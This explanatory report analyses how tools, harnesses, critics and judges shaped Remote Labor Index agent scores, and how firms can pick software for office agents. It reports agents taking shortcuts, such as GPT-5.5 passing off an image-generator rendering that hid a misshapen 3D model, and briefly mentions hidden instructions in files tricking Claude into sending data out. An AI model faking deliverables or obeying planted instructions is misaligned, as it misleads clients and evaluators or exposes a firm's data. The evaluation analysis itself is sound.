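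One published brief allows substitute software for one part of a project but requires the original program's file format for another. The client wants three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat. The agent may deliver the bathroom's 3D model as a SketchUp, 3ds Max or Blender file, so Blender is as acceptable as the other two. But the furniture layouts must all be in one DWG file, AutoCAD's format, so an agent without AutoCAD needs another way to write one.

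### The two rounds side by side

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July results. The projects and the standard for passing stayed the same, but almost everything on the agent's side changed.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Harness | OpenHands (commands), Scale AI's computer-use environment, or the developer's own product | Claude Code or Codex, each with an added tool for using the screen |
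| Programs | No published list | More than 30 on a Linux desktop |
| Image, speech and video generators | One of each in OpenHands | None listed, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default in the computer-use environment | 24 hours |
| Graphics processor | None mentioned | An Nvidia A100 when the task needs one |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
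| Reasoning setting | Not stated | High |
| Checking before delivery | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to check its own output | A separate critic agent |

The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the spending limit is reached.

The 2.5% came from Manus, a complete commercial product with its own tools, rather than from either of the two environments the researchers supplied. Most of Manus's work dates from June 2025. The headline rise therefore compares one company's product with another company's model in a different harness.

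Mazeika and colleagues don't list the programs on the machines used in October, so it is also unclear how many of the 30 programs were new. The higher spending limit would have made no difference by itself in October, when a deliverable cost $2.34 on average and no run cost more than $30. But a longer time limit and a critic give an agent more to spend money on, so these changes may have worked only in combination.

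### Looking for a run that changes one thing

To divide the rise between models and tools, someone would have to run an old model with the new tools or a new model with the old ones. Manus can't move to Claude Code, because it comes as a whole product, but GPT-5 could. It completed 4 projects in October, and Fable 5 completed 38 in July. If N(model, set-up) is the number of projects completed, the difference of 34 splits in the same way as the workbook scores in Calc and Excel:

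N(Fable 5, July) − N(GPT-5, October) = [N(Fable 5, July) − N(GPT-5, July)] + [N(GPT-5, July) − N(GPT-5, October)]

Nobody has published N(GPT-5, July), but the July results suggest an upper limit. GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects in July, and GPT-5 would probably not have done better with the same tools. If so, the new set-up accounts for at most 11 of the 34 projects, and the better model and its larger budget account for at least 23.

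The limit disappears if the calculation instead uses the new model in the old set-up. Suppose Fable 5 had completed 12 projects in October's set-up, with one hour and no critic. The better model would then account for 8 of the 34 and the set-up for 26. Both calculations could be right if Fable 5 can use the extra time and criticism much better than GPT-5 could. The published scores don't show whether the rise came mostly from better models or also needed the new tools.

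For the period between the two rounds, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork product, at 4.17%. The best score therefore went from 6 projects to 10 over several months and then jumped to 38. Because the jump came with both a new set-up and new models, these scores don't settle how much each contributed.

GPT-5 is the only model with published scores in two interfaces. It completed 4 projects with commands and 2 in the computer-use environment, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models can't yet take full advantage of such environments. A difference of two projects out of 240 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The team also had judges compare agents' deliverables directly and turned the results into ratings. GPT-5 was rated 436.7 with commands and 431.6 in the computer-use environment, so judges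 would prefer the command version about 51% of the time.

Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the interface. Mazeika and colleagues describe the image, speech and video generators only as part of the command set-up, but Scale AI's page says that all agents had them. If the paper is right, GPT-5 had a video generator only in the command set-up, which could easily change its result by two projects in a benchmark with so much multimedia work.

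GPT-5.2 also appears twice on the leaderboard, with 6 projects at a "medium" setting and 5 at "default". The labels suggest a difference in reasoning effort, not in tools. The Center for AI Safety says that the critic improves results in practice but gives no figure.

The missing experiment is to run Claude Opus 4.8 again without the critic. This would cost at most $12,000 in model fees (240 × $50) and take about 137 hours of judging at October's pace. Because so few projects pass, judges should also compare the two versions of each project directly, which can reveal an improvement even when both versions fail.

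Outsiders can't do this, because 230 of the projects are private. Even an agent as good as Fable 5 would probably complete only one or two of the ten public ones. Epoch AI takes the results on its *Remote Labor Index* page from the two organisations' leaderboards and marks the benchmark "Not enough info".

Scores have risen again since July. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic produce passable work on around a fifth of the projects. The article doesn't name the models or describe their tools, so readers can't tell whether the set-up changed again.

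### Comparing the models within the July round

The July models are easier to compare with each other, because they had the same desktop, programs and time limit. Scale AI's page gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, but anyone can calculate them from the number of projects. For small percentages, the Wilson interval works better than the simplest formula. If p is the share of n projects completed and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

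[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Model | Harness | Spending limit | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | $50 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8–10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | $50 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | $150 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |

The interval for Manus's 6 projects in October runs from 1.2% to 5.3%, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole rise to 15.8%. The intervals treat the 240 projects as a sample from a larger pool of similar work and don't allow for mistakes by the judges.

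The counts are inferred from the percentages. Scale AI says that only the 230 private projects count towards the scores, but a score of 6.25% would then mean 14.4 projects. It is exactly 15 out of 240, so the ten public projects seem to count as well. This matters a little because a model may have seen those ten in training, and they could add up to 4.2 points to its score.

Fable 5's count is the least certain. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier score of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that the team could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 of the 240 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% fits 38 projects out of 240, so the team probably finished evaluating the full set.

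Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects, which could be luck. The best case for a real difference is that Opus completed every project GPT-5.5 did, plus five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five extra projects would go to the same model about 6% of the time. The models also used different harnesses, so even a larger lead could not be attributed to the model alone.

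Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects, a lead of 7.5 points. In a project-by-project comparison, the standard error of that lead is between 1.7 and 3.1 points, depending on how many projects both models completed. The lead is more than twice even the larger standard error, so it is probably real.

But Fable 5's spending limit was three times as high. The Center for AI Safety chose the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, and set Fable 5's higher because the model costs more per token (the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work). If it costs three times as much per token, the two models could do the same amount of work, but if it costs twice as much, Fable 5 could do one and a half times as much, including more rounds with the critic. The Center says the critic helps turn extra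 budget into better work. Publishing how many runs reached the limit would show whether the difference mattered.

A buyer may prefer to compare the models at equal cost. A $150 limit is three quarters of what the median project cost when a professional did it, although the agent may spend much less.

None of the July results shows what the agents could do with the professionals' own software. The Center names 13 of the programs it supplied, and all of them are open-source:

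- 3D work: FreeCAD, OpenSCAD and Blender
- Pictures and page layout: Inkscape, Scribus and GIMP
- Video: ffmpeg and Kdenlive
- Sound and music: MuseScore, Audacity and LMMS
- Documents: LaTeX and LibreOffice

The Center says it aims to measure what a model can realistically achieve on a real commission, and the choice may suit that aim. But where the freelancer worked in AutoCAD or Photoshop, the agent had a substitute, so the comparison between them isn't entirely fair. Agents might do better in the original programs, or worse if they are less used to them. The Center could find out by giving the same model a Windows machine with AutoCAD and Photoshop for the projects whose briefs ask for those programs' files.

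### The judge has to operate the software too

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the work. The team adjusted a single threshold until the judge's overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then tested the judge on two models that they had not used to set the threshold.

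| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Wrong passes, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43) | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45) | 25 |

Therefore, if the human verdicts are correct, more than half of the automated judge's passes were wrong for both models. The judge had matched the overall rate on older work, but that did not ensure that it passed the right projects. It still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring the automation rate.

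The Center explains that a judge has to open each project in the right program, use that program competently and look at the work as a client would. Agents are still weak at this, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

For example, on what appears to be the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model delivered with it was misshapen and had no surface materials. A judge who looks only at the picture will pass it, because the judge has to open the model to see that the picture doesn't show the room the agent designed. A builder who relied on the picture would be working towards a room that isn't in any plan.

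The new critic may also have inflated the scores. In July, agents revised their work until an AI critic that opened files and took screenshots approved it. This may have removed the faults an AI judge would detect and left those only a person would find. The team had set the threshold using work from earlier agents, which apparently had no such critic. Applying the judge to work GPT-5.5 had produced without the critic would test this explanation. If this explanation is right, a change in the agents' tools also made the judge less reliable.

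Faked renderings are another reason to list generators among the tools. Mantas Mazeika, who led the October paper, told IT Brew that the team first noticed agents taking such shortcuts in the Remote Labor Index. He said simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes prevent them. An evaluator could also render the delivered 3D model again and compare the pictures, much as the verifier does for the animation task in *Agents' Last Exam*.

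### What to report about the tools

A published score should come with the following information:

- **Model and harness:** their versions, the reasoning setting, and any critic or other agent that helped with the work.
- **Software:** the operating system, every program and its version, any image, speech or video generators, and whether the agent could install more.
- **Interface:** whether the agent used the screen, commands or both, and which programs it actually used.
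- **Limits:** the time, hardware and money available for each task, and how many runs reached a limit.
- **The professionals' software:** the programs they used, and the tasks or file types that the evaluators excluded or converted.
- **Judging:** the programs in which the judges opened the work, and whether they inspected the project files as well as the finished pictures or documents.
- **Counts:** the number of tasks passed and attempted, with the results for each task if possible.
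- **Changes since the last score:** every difference in the set-up, and the result of at least one model that ran in both the old and the new one.

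## Choosing software for an agent at work

An organisation that deploys an agent knows things an evaluator often doesn't, such as which files the agent will receive and who will open them next. It may also already have the original program. For the month-end workbook, the finance department could have the agent operate Excel through its screen, control Excel through an add-in or an API, work in another program such as Calc, or edit the file with code on a separate machine.

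### Excel through its screen

An agent that clicks and types needs a desktop, and it will get in an employee's way if it uses theirs. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) introduces a service that rents desktops for agents to use. Each is a Cloud PC, a virtual Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. An agent checks one out for a task, then returns it for other agents to use. Administrators manage the machines with Microsoft's usual identity and device services. They can read logs of each session, and a person can step in while the agent is working.

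The machine is cheap to run: in the United States, Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour, with part hours rounded up, so a 20-minute update would cost $0.40. A machine that is always ready costs another $5 a month. Customers in the public preview also needed licences for Intune, which manages the devices, and Agent 365, which monitors and secures agents. Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month, according to *Microsoft Product Terms May 2026* (2026) by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. One licence covers all of a user's agents, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026).

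Excel needs its own licence, and the type depends on whether a person is present. Microsoft calls a bot "attended" if a person triggers it and works at the same workstation while it runs. Any other bot is unattended and needs a Microsoft 365 Unattended License for each physical or virtual machine. By this definition, an agent on its own Cloud PC seems to be unattended even if the accountant starts it. In one example from Microsoft's guidance, ten employees each have a bot that sends Excel reports from their desktop at midnight, which requires ten of these licences.

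The terms let an unattended bot run on the customer's dedicated hardware, on a virtual machine in Azure or on Windows 365 Enterprise. They don't mention Windows 365 for Agents, so a firm should ask Microsoft before installing Excel there.

Microsoft's terms require a licence for everyone the agent serves, so a firm can't save money by having one licensed agent do the Excel work of ten unlicensed people. SAMexpert reports that Microsoft widened this rule in May 2026 to cover automation of any kind. Customers also may not use the output of such automation to train AI models, which could rule out fine-tuning a model on recordings of the agent's work in Excel.

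This arrangement gives the agent everything the accountant has, including the macro and the waterfall chart, but it is usually the slowest. Microsoft's *Considerations for unattended automation of Office* describes some of its typical failures. Office was built for a person at the keyboard, so when something unexpected happens, it opens a dialog box and waits. An older script would hang there. An agent that reads the screen can answer the dialog, but it may agree to something the accountant would have refused, such as saving without the macros.

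An agent's account may lack access to a file or leave its own name in the file's properties. Buttons can move after an update, which may reach users at different times. Long sessions can become unstable, so Microsoft advises customers to monitor Office and restart it when necessary. Customers who run several copies of a program should put each on a separate virtual machine. Microsoft licenses unattended use but offers it "as is" and doesn't count these problems as defects.

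Administrators must also decide what the agent may do alone. Microsoft recommends letting an agent run unattended when the work is predictable and an error would do little harm, and involving a person in financial transactions and anything that needs judgement. A single task can include both kinds of work. For example, the agent could collect September's entries overnight, wait for the accountant's approval in the morning and then finish the workbook.

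### Excel through an add-in or an API

Anthropic offers an add-in that puts Claude in a sidebar inside Excel. Anthropic says the add-in can directly sort, filter, apply conditional formatting, and edit pivot tables and charts. It can also draw on a firm's other systems through connectors. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365*, the add-in highlights the cells it has changed and saves nothing until the user agrees.

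Setting this up takes much less work than providing a separate desktop, and the workbook never leaves Excel. The accountant has to be there, though, so the add-in won't run overnight. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Excel*, an older help page, the add-in doesn't support macros or VBA, and the firm's audit logs don't include its activity. The page also lists conditional formatting as unsupported, but the add-in now supports it, so other limits may have changed too. The accountant can check whether the add-in now handles macros by asking for a small change to the macro in a copy of the workbook. If it can't make the change, she can still run the macro herself and leave the rest to Claude.

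For unattended work, Microsoft recommends its Graph API over a running copy of Office. Graph gives programs access to mail, calendars and files in Microsoft's cloud, and it can calculate Excel workbooks there. Microsoft designed it for unattended use, so no dialog box will interrupt the agent. A developer has to connect the agent, and an administrator has to decide which files its account can access. The main risk is again that Graph lacks an operation the agent needs, such as running VBA macros, which requires the desktop version of Excel.

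Connectors for design software need the same check. A connector that can brighten a photograph but returns a flattened image is no use to a client who asked for an adjustment layer.

### Another program, or code in a sandbox

A firm can run as many copies of Calc on Linux as it likes without a Microsoft licence. Calc is a sensible choice when nobody has to continue the work in Excel, for instance when the agent reads supplier spreadsheets and produces a PDF summary. When the workbook has to go back to the accountant, the conversion can damage it, as with the waterfall chart.

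The remaining option is a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent edits files with code. Anthropic introduced this for Claude in September 2025 (*Claude can now create and edit files*, 2025). Claude writes and runs Python or JavaScript, and the user downloads the finished file. Files can be up to 30 MB. The user doesn't have to install anything or buy the agent a copy of Excel, although making files uses more of a Claude plan's allowance than ordinary chat. OpenAI's models had a similar arrangement in the GDPval tests.

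The main question about permissions is whether the sandbox can reach the internet. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that someone could hide instructions in a file that trick Claude into sending the firm's data elsewhere. Organisations can block network access, allow only the sites that supply software packages, add chosen domains, or open almost everything. Blocking access doesn't close connections made through MCP, so an administrator has to check those separately. The page gives two defaults for network access on Anthropic's Team plan, off in one place and limited to package sites in another, so an administrator should check the actual setting.

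Even a sandbox may contain a substitute program. Anthropic publishes a spreadsheet "skill", a set of instructions and scripts for Claude, called *XLSX creation, editing, and analysis*. It assigns workbook editing to openpyxl and bulk data to pandas, both Python libraries. But openpyxl saves formulas without their results, so a preview of the file may show empty cells. According to the copy of the skill on Smithery, a directory of tools for agents, a script therefore has LibreOffice calculate every formula and save the file again.

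A workbook can pass through LibreOffice even when nobody chose it, which puts any feature LibreOffice handles badly at risk. For example, a sum of TRUE values could change when Excel later recalculates it. openpyxl also has gaps, such as dropping macros unless the script tells it to keep them when opening the file.

### Whether a colleague can continue the work

The most important requirement in use is that a colleague can open the file in the original program and keep working on it. A firm can test this before it involves an agent. Someone opens a copy of the workbook in the agent's software, saves it without changing anything and opens the result in Excel. Any damage must come from the software. If there is none, the agent does the task on a fresh copy and the accountant checks the finished workbook in Excel. Any new damage comes from the agent's actions or from a software function that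 the first test didn't use.

| Part of the workbook | What to do in Excel | Signs of damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas | Compare the formulas in all cells that the task left alone, then force a full recalculation | A plain number in place of a formula, or a result that changes on recalculation |
| Macros | Run the macro on some invented October entries | A file type that can't hold macros, an old version of the code, or an error |
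| Links | Change one ledger entry, refresh the pivot table and look at the chart, then check the list of linked workbooks | A chart that stays the same, or a link to a folder on the agent's machine |
| Layout | Save each sheet as a PDF before and after, and compare them | Missing charts, cut-off columns, lost colours or changed page breaks |
| Tracked changes | Look for earlier comments and changes, and try to identify the agent's edits | Missing comments, or no way to tell which cells the agent changed |

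The workbook fails if Excel offers to repair it on opening. A script can compare the formulas in a few seconds, but checking the macro and the chart requires Excel, ideally the version the staff use.

Word and Excel handle tracked changes differently. In Word, an agent can record each edit in the document for a colleague to accept or reject. Recent versions of Excel can list who changed which cell if the file is in Microsoft's cloud, but the list won't show separate edits if the agent worked on a copy elsewhere and uploaded it as a replacement. Highlighting the changed cells helps, but someone has to remove the colour later. Comparing the original and edited versions cell by cell is more reliable and also shows changes the agent didn't mention.

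The accountant should then do a little real work in the returned file, such as importing the first week of October. If that takes her ten minutes longer than usual, the firm should subtract those ten minutes from the time the agent saved.

### Tools made for agents or the staff's own

A firm's agent may not work best with software made for people, such as Excel. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested an alternative with SWE-agent, a system for fixing software bugs. They gave GPT-4 a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code. The viewer showed a limited part of a file at a time, and the editor rejected changes that contained syntax errors. GPT-4 fixed more bugs with these commands than with an ordinary command line.

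Newer evidence is mixed. The tools that Gu and colleagues added to a command line helped GPT-5.3 Codex but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. SWE-agent's makers later released mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Newer models may no longer make the mistakes that special commands prevent. But a better model alone might not make up for a missing operation. GPT-5.5 passed far more tasks after Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added the missing operations to their commands.

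The way a tool reports errors may also matter. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test of 12 models on 507 business tasks, such as adding a request to a hotel booking. In 77.5% of the failed runs, on average, the agent met a tool error or an unsuccessful search and didn't recover from it. Microsoft didn't test whether clearer messages would have helped. One tool for agents, the recalculation script in Anthropic's skill, returns the number of formulas and errors as text, whereas a person would scan the sheet for cells marked #REF!.

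The case for giving an agent the staff's own tools depends on the people who work with it. If the agent works in Excel, an accountant can take over halfway through, and the instructions she wrote for a new colleague will mostly work for the agent too. Microsoft presents its unattended licence as a way to run automation on the same version of Office as the staff, which removes one source of differences between the agent's file and theirs. A special tool for the agent needs someone to maintain it. If the accountant adds a column to the ledger, a command written for the old layout may put the figures in the wrong place.

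An agent and a person can use the same program through different interfaces. The agent can edit the pivot table through the add-in while the accountant uses the mouse, and both work on the same file in Excel. The agent also doesn't need Excel for every step. It could match invoices to ledger entries in Python, where a script can check thousands of rows, and enter only the results through the add-in. The accountant's objection to special tools applies mainly to the step that writes her workbook. If she will never edit the output, the objection matters little, and the firm can choose whichever software is fastest and most accurate.

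### Carrying a score over to different software

A firm will often find a published score for an agent that worked with different software from its own. The firm can still use the score as a starting point if it lists the differences, repeats some of the tasks in its own set-up and revises the expected success rate.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides delegated work into the task, the model, the harness, the workspace (the files and programs the agent works with), the outcome and its verification. The firm can use these as headings for its list and write down under each what the evaluation used and what the firm itself will use.

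The numbers in this example are invented. In an evaluation, an agent passed 224 of 300 workbook tasks, or 74.7%. The agent controlled Excel with scripts, and a program checked the cell values. The firm wants to use the same model and harness, but in a sandbox with openpyxl and LibreOffice. It will count a workbook as correct only if the workbook passes the round-trip check in Excel. The firm reruns 20 randomly chosen tasks of each kind.

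| Kind of workbook | Tasks in the evaluation | Passed in Excel | Share of the firm's work | Passed in the firm's rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas and formatting | 200 | 80% | 50% | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Pivot tables | 70 | 70% | 30% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Macros or newer charts | 30 | 50% | 20% | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The firm has more of the difficult workbooks than the evaluation had, so it first weights the published results by its own mix of work:

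0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 71%

It then does the same with the results of the rerun:

0.5 × 75% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 54%

The firm should therefore expect about 54%, not 74.7%. If w is a kind's share of the work, p its pass rate in the rerun and n the number of tasks rerun, the standard error is

√(Σ w²p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 6 points

The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 66%. Sixty tasks are too few for a precise forecast, but they are enough to show that the published score is too high for this firm.

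The drop from 71% to 54% reflects both the change of software and the stricter check. If the evaluators have kept the finished workbooks, the firm can apply its round-trip check to those too. If that lowers the 71% to 66%, for example, the check accounts for 5 of the 17 points and the change of software for about 12.

Weighting by the kind of work can matter more than it does here. In the ThinkingBox tests, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 74.9% of trials on retail tasks and 14.7% on car insurance. A car insurer that relied on the model's average of 37.9% would have expected more than twice as many successes as it got.

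Repeating each task shows whether the failures are predictable. GPT-5.4 had the best average in the same tests, 65.4%, and passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 25.3% in all 20. If an agent always succeeds on some workbooks and always fails on others, the firm can learn which ones to give it, but if it passes every workbook about half the time, someone has to check them all.

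In the invented example, the firm could send only the workbooks with formulas and formatting to the sandbox. Its best estimate for these is 75%, but with 20 tasks the 95% interval is 53% to 89%, so it should test more of them first. It could try Excel on a cloud desktop for the workbooks with macros. The 50% from the evaluation wouldn't apply directly to that set-up either, because the evaluated agent used scripts and this one would use the screen. The firm would need to test another sample there and repeat its tests whenever the model, harness or office software changes.
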